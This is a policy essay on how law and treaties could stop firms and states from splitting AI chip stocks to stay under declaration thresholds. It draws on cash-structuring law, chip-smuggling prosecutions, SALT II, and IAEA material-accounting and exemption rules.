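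A drug-discovery firm might have 112 H100s, 16 in each of seven offices, and have declared none of them. If it bought them in its own name, a prosecutor can prove the total from invoices and serial numbers. If seven companies hold them, the prosecutor must prove that one person controls all seven.

It should be easier to prove that a firm knew of the duty than it is with cash. The chip law need not require proof that the firm knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement from the cash law when it overturned *Ratzlaf*. The chip law could also require sellers to give each buyer a one-page notice of the duty and keep a signed copy, which would add little to the price of a server that costs more than $200,000.

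Purpose is the hardest element, because several people shape a firm's decision. The engineers may want servers near the laboratories, the finance director may like the cheap rent, and the lawyer may have pointed out that small companies needn't declare anything. Under South Africa's wording for cash ("in whole or in part"), the lawyer's remark could be enough to convict. Under Australia's ("sole or dominant"), the firm would not be guilty if rent was its main reason. A better test might be whether the firm would have split the chips without the duty to declare them, since older budgets and leases can help answer that.

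The law must also settle whose purpose counts. American courts can generally hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits at work, partly for the company's benefit. But employees can also deceive their employer. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts that Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits when one customer's orders grew. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder and a manager worked to lift the holds. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which says that its own people deceived it.

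### Ordinary reasons to spread chips out

Most firms with chips in several places have a reason that has nothing to do with a threshold, and the reason usually leaves records.

| Reason | Records an honest firm should have | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast service for nearby users | Local customer contracts and network traffic | Every site is in the same district |
| Too little power at one site | A refusal from the landlord or electricity company, dated before the move | The old site still has spare capacity |
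| Separate research groups | Separate budgets and logs of each group's work | One person approves every purchase and runs every server |
| Stock for resale | Price lists and a history of sales | The same chips stay for a year, running at full load |

Prosecutors would look for signs of evasion, and the smuggling cases contain several, including timing. Two Chinese nationals allegedly exported chips through ALX Solutions, a California company founded 20 days after the licence requirement for those chips began, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Timing proves little by itself, though, because honest firms also consult lawyers and put their affairs in order when a new rule arrives.

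A chip holding just below the ceiling is weaker evidence of intent than a cash deposit just below the reporting threshold. A shop's takings vary from day to day, so MacPherson's run of deposits between $9,000 and $9,200 needed an explanation. But twelve eight-chip servers hold 96 chips and thirteen hold 104, so under a ceiling of 100 many honest owners would stop at 96. An authority with a register could compare the number of owners at 96 before and after the rule. A jump would suggest that some owners were avoiding the ceiling, but it would not identify them.

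Shared money and staff are better evidence of who controls the chips than of why the chips are held separately. Morrison Foerster lists a payer with no apparent connection to the buyer as one warning sign. If one account pays for servers at seven supposedly independent companies, the companies need to explain why, though they may have a good reason, such as a common investor or a leasing firm.

Nominee owners are the strongest marker. Prosecutors allege that one smuggling group bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. A firm may have an innocent reason to buy through a little-known subsidiary, such as keeping its plans from competitors, but it would find it much harder to explain why a friend with no use for the chips should own them.

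Physical capacity is also worth checking. BIS treats it as a warning sign if a customer lacks the space, power and cooling for the chips it buys. For split holdings, the warning sign would usually be spare capacity, as when a firm rents seven small offices despite having a half-empty server hall.

### What the smuggling cases prove

No one has faced trial for splitting a stock of AI chips. The closest cases concern exports to China without a licence. Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors announced in December 2025, is one of the largest. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reported that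 prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China.

The Supermicro case followed in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes about $2.5 billion of servers sold to one company in Southeast Asia, many of which allegedly went on to China. In October, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, over another $300 million.

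| Defendants | Offences charged | Main evidence of knowledge | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and his company (Gatekeeper) | Smuggling and unlawful export | False shipping papers; over $50 million from China | Guilty |
| Benlin Yuan (Gatekeeper) | Conspiracy to violate export controls | Group chats about hiding the destination | Not guilty |
| Fanyue Gong (Gatekeeper) | Conspiracy to smuggle | Chats about relabelling; a worker's account | Not guilty |
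| Liaw, Chang and Sun (Supermicro) | Conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Encrypted messages; fake servers shown to inspectors | Sun guilty; Liaw not guilty; Chang a fugitive when charged |
| Lui | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | False papers given to manufacturers | None reported |

The Wire China reported the pleas of Gong and Yuan, and The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported Sun's plea, which also covered conspiracy to obstruct justice. The charges against those who deny them remain unproven.

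None of the charges depended on whether an order was split. Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million in a single purchase, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Smaller orders would still have needed a licence, because the rule for China covers even one H100. The Gatekeeper buyers did use straw purchasers, but allegedly to hide where the chips were going. Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China's AI Factories* claims that one ALX founder advised the other to "slice orders". Morrison Foerster's summary of the complaint doesn't mention this, and the charge was unlicensed export in any case.

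The cases are more useful for seeing how prosecutors show what a defendant knew. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) sets out the evidence against Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia. Agents had detained about $30 million of mislabelled equipment in New Jersey. The intended recipients thought an undercover agent had stolen it and offered him $1 million for its return. Yuan arranged for six people to inspect the goods before the payment. He answered "Alright" when a contact in a group chat asked him to make sure the inspectors didn't mention China.

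After the agents kept the chips, Yuan's associates discussed a false story about who had bought them. One planning document described a company in the story as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS", and included a suggestion to build it a website. Yuan warned that the dates in the papers were wrong and that changing the customer would look obvious. The chats could also help his defence, because he had earlier asked what the logistics company had to do with the goods and wanted a reply "based on the facts".

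Part of the evidence against Gong comes from a worker he hired to cover NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented brand. According to the Justice Department's complaint, Gong never told the man why, but the man suspected "it was not a good thing" and had learned from online videos that such chips could not go to China. A court may well find that suspicion natural in someone covering up labels, but someone installing a 16-chip server in an ordinary office would have no reason to suspect anything.

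A splitting case would usually lack this kind of evidence. Smugglers need false labels, false customs forms and lies to inspectors because the export itself is illegal. A firm that spreads chips over seven offices can use true labels and accurate invoices, and the only incriminating evidence may be a conversation. The known smuggling cases involve people who left traces, so they can't be used to estimate how often a careful group succeeds.

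### What an intent offence would add

An aggregation rule can cover only the links its drafters thought of. Suppose a firm with 150 chips sells 60 to a friendly company and keeps an option to buy them back at the same price in a year. The friendly company has its own staff and chooses what the chips do, so a test of common control would probably count only 90 chips as the firm's. The model offence covers the sale if the firm would not have made it without the ceiling, even if the drafters did not foresee this kind of arrangement.

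The offence also covers people who help. A dealer who advises a customer to order through five companies, or an accountant who registers them, could face charges personally. Managers who might accept a fine as a business expense are less likely to risk prison.

Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than with cash. Someone might take $10,000 to a bank without having read the rules, but few people spend $500,000 on chips without advice. However, advice also helps the defence, because a well-advised firm can write down an honest-sounding reason for each site before it buys anything, and its discussions with its lawyers are normally confidential. The offence may therefore work best against buyers who are careless about what they write.

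### Slow, local and sometimes misdirected

Criminal cases take time. In Gatekeeper, agents heard about the New Jersey chips on 10 May 2025 and removed them three days later, but did not arrest Yuan until 28 November. A hundred H100s pooled in one building could finish a training run above the draft treaty's limit in less time than that. Lui was arrested about two years after the shipments he allegedly arranged. The quick and useful step in Gatekeeper was removing the chips, which agents did before charging anyone over them.

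Punishment may also be light enough for some people to risk. Conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, but in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

A court can punish only people it can reach. Chang was abroad when prosecutors announced the charges, and at least two of the people who allegedly gave instructions in the Yuan case appear to be in China. Other countries can bring their own cases, as Taiwan did when it indicted nine people over exports of NVIDIA chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. They could prosecute splitting only if their own law made it a crime.

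The offence can also catch harmless conduct, as the IRS's seizures of lawful money showed. A biology laboratory might keep its second group of servers in a separate company to avoid the nuisance of registration. It would be guilty under the model text even if it never attempted anything close to a dangerous training run. Prosecutors could decline such cases, but the laboratory would depend on their judgment.

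### Civil duty, presumption or crime

Lawmakers could instead make the owner responsible for the total regardless of motive, or draw a presumption from the markers and let the owner rebut it.

| | Civil duty without intent | Rebuttable presumption | Criminal offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority shows | One person controls more than 100 undeclared chips | Markers such as nominee owners and a shared payer | Control, knowledge of the duty, and purpose |
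| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not, then the holder must answer | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Holder's best answer | "I don't control those chips" | Records of separate owners, budgets and work | Any reasonable doubt |
| Consequence | Declaration and a fine | Chips counted together and kept in place | Prison or a criminal fine |
| What it needs | A register and a definition of control | Published triggers, a deadline and an independent tribunal | Investigators, informants and a defendant within reach |

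Export law already has civil penalties, which BIS handles, and criminal prosecution by the Justice Department for deliberate violations, and the two often run side by side. Civil penalties can be large. Morrison Foerster describes a July 2025 settlement in which an American chip-design software company paid a $95 million administrative penalty and forfeited $45 million. But a fine does little to deter a shell company whose only asset is a server, so a civil rule for chips should also make the person who controls the company liable.

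The drug-discovery firm with 112 chips shows why the civil duty should come first. It is 12 chips over the ceiling and may have lost count. An authority could give it 30 days to file a list of addresses and fine it only if it failed to. The authority would not have to establish the firm's intent from what the lawyer said to the finance director.

A presumption would help most in deciding whether several companies are under common control. If they share a payer and an administrator, and their registered owners seem to have no use for chips, the authority could treat them as one holder until they prove otherwise. Honest companies can usually do this, because they know who owns them and what their servers are for. The presumption should require more than one marker, or a purchasing consortium of 20 laboratories would have to defend itself every year.

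Presuming a purpose of evasion is riskier. Australia makes cash customers disprove that purpose in a criminal trial, but American constitutional law generally forbids making a defendant disprove an element of the crime. In the United States, the presumption would therefore belong in a civil case, where purpose might increase the fine. In a related area, BIS guidance from 2025 already presumes that dealings in certain China-linked AI chips break export law.

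The criminal offence would then cover only people who use nominees, lie to the authority or move chips after an order to keep them in place. Even for them, the lie may be easier to prove than the reason for the split. Every owner of more than one H100-equivalent could sign a yearly statement naming the person who decides how the chips are used. The man with 60 companies would need 60 friends to sign false statements. A prosecutor would only have to show that a friend knew the statement was untrue, and each friend would have a strong reason to name him before another friend did.

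## Could such rules bind states?

The man with 60 companies lives under a government that can search his offices and put him on trial. No higher authority can do that to a government that scatters its own chips. In banking terms, the state would be the customer who splits the cash, the bank that files the report and the prosecutor who decides whether to bring a case. A treaty on AI chips has to work on such a state without a confession or a conviction.

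### Why treaties seldom turn on motive

The International Court of Justice hears cases between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and even there intent is hard to prove. Bosnia sued Serbia under the Genocide Convention, which defines genocide by the intent behind it. In 2007 the court ruled that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide, but did not find that Serbia had committed it. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the massacre, a failure it could judge from what Serbia knew and did at the time.

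Evidence of another government's motive usually comes from spying, and few states will expose their sources to prove a case. Arms-control treaties therefore tend to limit things that the other side can count. Scher and colleagues defend the numerical limits in their draft treaty partly because they leave less room for disputes over wording. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, whatever their purpose.

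The 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, usually called SALT II, applied the same idea to whole arsenals. It limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile silos, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers, wherever they were based. This aggregate threshold for a state was practical because satellites could see most of these launchers and bombers.

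Counting launchers left a gap, since a side could keep spare missiles next to a silo to reload it and fire again. The negotiators closed the gap with another rule about conduct. Neither side could store intercontinental missiles at launch sites "in excess of normal deployment requirements", or develop systems for reloading quickly. An accuser would still have to argue about what was normal, but would not have to establish the purpose of the extra missiles.

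### The promise not to circumvent

In Article XII of SALT II, each side promised more generally not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". This non-circumvention clause is the treaty counterpart of a ban on structuring, although it doesn't mention purpose.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what the non-circumvention clause should cover. The *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) had an article on non-circumvention and a separate one on transfers. The Soviet Union wanted to ban transfers of strategic weapons to other countries. The United States refused because it shared missile technology with its NATO allies, and only the general non-circumvention clause survived. The United States then assured its allies that the clause only stated a duty that every party to a treaty already has, and would not disturb existing cooperation.

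In December 1979, NATO decided to station American cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe. The missiles could reach Soviet territory, but SALT II did not count them as strategic launchers. In 1984 the Soviet government formally accused the United States of circumventing the treaty. The United States held that a weapon outside the treaty's limits could not circumvent them. The wording of Article XII fits either reading.

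No judge could choose between them; complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegates met in private and neither side could outvote the other. The treaty also never formally took effect. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. International law still obliged both countries not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until they made clear that they would not join. Both largely kept to the numerical limits for several years, until the United States deliberately exceeded one in November 1986.

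A chip treaty would need a clause of this kind, because a state could put 50,000 chips in the data centres of a friendly country that had not joined. A broad promise like Article XII would lead to the same argument about what counts as circumvention. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for nuclear inspection agreements, has more practical wording. Agreements based on it cover nuclear material in peaceful activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". If a chip treaty used the same wording, the 50,000 chips would count towards the stock of the state that controls them, and nobody would have to decide whether moving them abroad was circumvention.

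### One kilogram for a whole country

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Under these safeguards, each state keeps accounts of its material, and the IAEA checks them through inspections, partly by taking its own measurements.

Small amounts can be exempt, which creates the same problem as small caches of chips. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. If every laboratory could keep 30 grams without checks, 267 laboratories would have that much between them. Paragraph 37 of the model agreement prevents this with an exemption ceiling. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt material, but the exempted total for the whole country may never exceed these amounts:

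| Material | National ceiling |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium together | 1 kilogram, with uranium weighted by its enrichment |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5 per cent enrichment | 10 tonnes |
| More depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The weighting works much like the H100-equivalent. For uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, the rule multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so a kilogram at 90 per cent counts as 0.9 kilograms. Below 20 per cent, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment.

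Suppose 20 laboratories each have 30 grams of plutonium, and a factory has 50 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent. The plutonium comes to 0.6 kilograms. The uranium counts as 50 × 5 × 0.04², or 0.4 kilograms, which brings the total to the one-kilogram ceiling. A 21st laboratory with 30 grams must then accept safeguards, even though the amount is trivial and nobody suspects the laboratory of anything.

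Because the state has to request each exemption, the IAEA knows how much exempt material there is. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*, the US government asks the IAEA for the exemption, and the exempted material must stay within the limits of the safeguards agreements. But under the draft chip treaty, small stocks stay undeclared by default, so nobody could tell when a country had reached a national ceiling.

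Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which also covers uranium that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards. These states report every location with more than 10 tonnes. Locations with between 1 and 10 tonnes go into a national total, which the state reports if it exceeds 10 tonnes. Twelve depots with 2 tonnes each would therefore be reported as 24 tonnes, but a hundred depots with 0.9 tonnes each, 90 tonnes in total, would not be reported. Excluding caches below one H100-equivalent would leave a similar gap for chips.

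### Sudden and gradual diversion

Under the model agreement, safeguards should detect in good time when a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The last phrase means that the IAEA does not have to show what the material was for.

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion of nuclear material, in which a state takes a significant quantity in a short time, from protracted diversion, in which it takes the same amount in small portions over a longer period, such as a year. Protracted diversion resembles structuring, since each portion is small enough to pass for a measurement error.

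To detect it, the plant's operator and the IAEA draw up a balance for each period:

*Unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

The balance is rarely zero at a plant that handles liquids and powders, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Suppose a state removes 8 kilograms of plutonium over a year from a plant whose monthly balances are typically off by 0.5 kilograms. About 0.67 kilograms go missing each month, which could easily be an error. But errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If they are independent, 12 of them typically add up to 0.5 × √12, or 1.7 kilograms. The removals add up to 8 kilograms, so they show clearly in the yearly total even though they would not in any single month.

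This test is weaker at large plants, because the errors grow with the amount of material. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can account for it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity. An instrument that always reads slightly low would also produce a steady apparent loss, even if nothing had been stolen.

### A national balance for chips

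The same sum works for a country's AI chips. Suppose a state that makes no chips of its own joins a treaty with 500,000 H100-equivalents. Its first year might look like this:

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Declared stock on 1 January | 500,000 |
| Made during the year | 0 |
| Imported | + 120,000 |
| Exported | − 10,000 |
| Certified as destroyed | − 30,000 |
| **Expected on 31 December** | **580,000** |
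| Found in monitored facilities | 560,000 |
| Registered small holdings elsewhere | 12,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **8,000** |

The missing chips would fill 500 caches of 16. The inspectors have not found any of these caches, and they don't know whether the chips are with a ministry, a smuggling ring or 500 careless laboratories. But they know how many chips are missing, which they could not have learned by visiting offices one at a time.

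Now suppose the treaty allows each state 16,000 H100-equivalents in small holdings outside monitored facilities, and counts missing chips towards that ceiling. This state has 12,000 registered and 8,000 missing, so it is 4,000 over. It can comply by finding 4,000 of the missing chips or by moving 4,000 of the registered ones into monitored facilities. Leaving a cache off the register doesn't help, because its chips would still count as missing. Dividing the chips among more companies doesn't help either, because the ceiling covers every company in the country.

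Choosing the ceiling is harder. The nuclear limit of 1 kilogram is an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium. For chips, a comparable quantity might be the number that could complete a banned training run in 30 days, about 390 H100s on the draft treaty's assumptions. An eighth of that is 49 chips, which would allow an entire country only three caches. To be acceptable to governments, the ceiling would have to be far higher.

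A national ceiling of 16,000 chips would not prevent a banned run, because that many chips in one building could finish one in less than 18 hours, or about 500 in a year. The ceiling would only limit how large a secret programme could grow. A much lower ceiling for each private owner would still be necessary, and inspectors would still have to notice caches being brought together.

Paragraph 37 sets the same ceiling for every state, which would also work badly for chips. A ceiling of 16,000 chips might be too low for universities and small firms in the United States, while 100 smaller countries could keep 1.6 million between them. A ceiling proportional to each country's declared stock would be fairer, but it would reward countries for having more chips.

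### Many small gaps in one direction

A state could also keep each gap small. Suppose it hides 400 chips every quarter, and late deliveries and clerical mistakes typically put the quarterly balance out by 500 in either direction:

| Quarters added together | Chips hidden | Typical honest error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 500 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 3,600 | 1,500 | 2.4 |
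| 16 | 6,400 | 2,000 | 3.2 |

Statisticians often treat a result as significant when it reaches about three times its typical error. Reaching that threshold here would take almost four years, and by then the state would have hidden about 6,000 chips. A simpler test uses only whether each result is a shortfall or a surplus. If the two are equally likely, the chance of eight shortfalls in a row is 1 in 256.

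Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because they carry serial numbers. If the register is complete and 400 chips are missing, inspectors can list the serial number and last known holder of each. The state then has to produce those chips or explain what happened to them, and inspectors don't have to wait four years. The statistical test remains useful where serial numbers are missing or unreliable, for instance if a factory understates its output.

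An honest state could also fail the test. If its universities throw away 100 dead chips every quarter without telling anyone, its balance will fall short by 100 each quarter. Under the draft treaty those chips stay on the books, so the government would have a reason to make the universities report them.

Balances are too slow to catch an abrupt diversion. A state that emptied a monitored data centre of 10,000 H100s overnight could finish a banned run in 1.2 days, but the draft requires a new register only every 90 days. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of weapon-ready plutonium within a month. For chips, the target would have to be hours, and only cameras, seals or resident inspectors could meet it.

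### What the balance cannot see

The opening figure is the weakest entry. If the state in the example had 600,000 H100-equivalents but declared only 500,000, every later balance could reconcile while the other 100,000 stayed hidden.

The IAEA met this problem in North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Plutonium's composition changes as it ages, so inspectors could use samples to estimate when it had been separated, and the samples suggested several occasions. A chip contains no similar evidence of who has owned it. Inspectors would have to compare the opening figure with manufacturers' sales records, which don't cover all the chips that reached a country through intermediaries. The problem would shrink with time, since Scher and colleagues put the normal working life of an AI chip at only a few years, but the first years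 of a treaty may matter most.

Consumer hardware is a second gap. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has about a third of an H100's computing capacity, so about 48 of them equal a cache of 16 H100s. A balance limited to data-centre chips would miss them, but including every gaming computer would add millions of entries and large unintentional errors.

Smuggling by private traders also distorts the balance. If they take 5,000 chips from a hall in Malaysia to a buyer in another country, Malaysia's account is short by 5,000 even if its government knew nothing. The receiving country's account still balances, because the chips never entered it, so suspicion would fall on the wrong state. Under the IAEA model, states must have procedures for comparing the sender's records of nuclear material with the recipient's. The same check on chips would catch a false entry in either country's records,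 but not a shipment missing from both.

A state that makes its own chips could also understate production. Inspectors could check its reported figure against inputs such as fast memory, since each H100 uses five working stacks. The draft treaty would place both memory and chip production under monitoring, and would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

### What the draft treaty does instead

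Scher and colleagues' draft has no national balance or exemption ceiling, although its registers, transfer approvals and destruction certificates would supply much of the data needed for both. It deals with dispersal by states in three other ways.

The first, in Article V(1)(c), bars states from spreading their AI chips over so many places that monitoring them all becomes "infeasible". If the technical body asks, a state must gather its chips into fewer monitored facilities. The rule concerns effects, so a state with 3,000 sites would be in breach if inspectors could not cover them, even if every site had an innocent origin. For comparison, the IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide.

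However, the clause may not cover small caches. It refers to all AI chips, but it appears among the rules for declared facilities, and Article V(2) explicitly allows small stocks to stay outside those facilities. It also sets no numerical limit, so a state could argue that monitoring would be feasible with more inspectors. The technical body could avoid that argument by using its power to demand consolidation, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. A fixed limit on the number of sites, or a national ceiling on chips held outside them, would be harder to dispute.

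The second method is the challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Any state may request one based on credible information about dangerous AI activities. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision, and until then officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No state has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

At that rate, visiting 1,000 known caches would take 50 years, so challenge inspections are useful mainly for following up specific tips about large sites. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a few people with a van could empty a cache well before the 24 hours ended unless officials were already at the site.

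Getting an inspection approved is a bigger obstacle. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed how inspections are approved. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, yet no member requested one in the first 25 years. Under the draft, the governing council must approve an inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory.

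The third method is a presumption. Under Article II(2)(a), AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The draft allows the most severe responses, including military strikes, only against activities "aimed at" developing or deploying such a system, so anyone who proves the forbidden run does not also have to prove why the state carried it out.

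The presumption covers training but not hoarding chips. A state with 6,000 caches and no detectable training run would have broken the chip rules at most, and its accusers would still have to show what it intended. The presumption is also severe because the article doesn't provide for rebuttal. Training a weather model slightly above the limit without approval would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, unless the technical body had already exempted that kind of work.

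A milder presumption would suit caches better. If chips are missing from a state's balance, the treaty could treat them as an undeclared cluster until the state accounts for them. The state would face a duty to explain, more inspections or a ban on new imports, but never force. IAEA safeguards already work somewhat like this. The agency's Board can act when inspectors cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, without finding that one has, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or as a violation itself.

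### Intrusion, private actors and politics

Governments may refuse to let foreigners count chips in military or intelligence buildings, even though counting requires much less access than checking what the chips do. Under nuclear safeguards, a state may withdraw nuclear material for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors, but must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition. Following this precedent, a chip treaty could include military chips in its count as a single total declared by the state. The accuracy of that total would depend on the state's honesty, and a government that wanted to hide chips would have a strong incentive to classify them as military.

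The burden on civilians is harder to justify. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and one of their safeguards is to leave small-scale computing alone. A national balance that counts single H100s would remove that safeguard. Forcing small owners to move their servers would also cost money. Scher and colleagues expect that the US government might have to use its power to take private property for public use, and pay compensation. A balance needs only a list of addresses, which would intrude less than relocation.

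A state could also let a private company hoard chips and deny knowing about it. The draft leaves little room for this defence, because each state must ensure that every covered cluster in its jurisdiction is in a declared facility, whoever owns it. A national balance would extend that responsibility to small caches. This would be unfair to a weak government that could not stop smugglers on its territory, which is another reason to begin by asking for an explanation and offering help with the search. Insiders might reveal whether the government was complicit or unable to stop the hoarding. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum but no payment, since other states might see that as paying citizens to betray their countries.

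The most serious objection is political. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, in an attack it had prepared well before the vote. Under the draft chip treaty, only the United States and China would judge other states' compliance at first, and each could use a veto to protect itself and its friends.

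Separating measurement from judgments about violations would help. After each inspection, the IAEA states how much nuclear material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is, without accusing the state of anything. A chip treaty could require its technical body to share each state's balance with all members, without a vote or veto, and set a fixed first consequence for a gap above the ceiling. The draft already presumes that members' chip purchases will normally be approved, and suspending that presumption until the gap closed would be a suitable consequence.

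That would hurt a country that imports its chips. It would matter much less to China, which is building its own supply chain, or to the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. The balance could give either of those two a reliable warning about the other, but the response would depend on what the warned country was willing to do.
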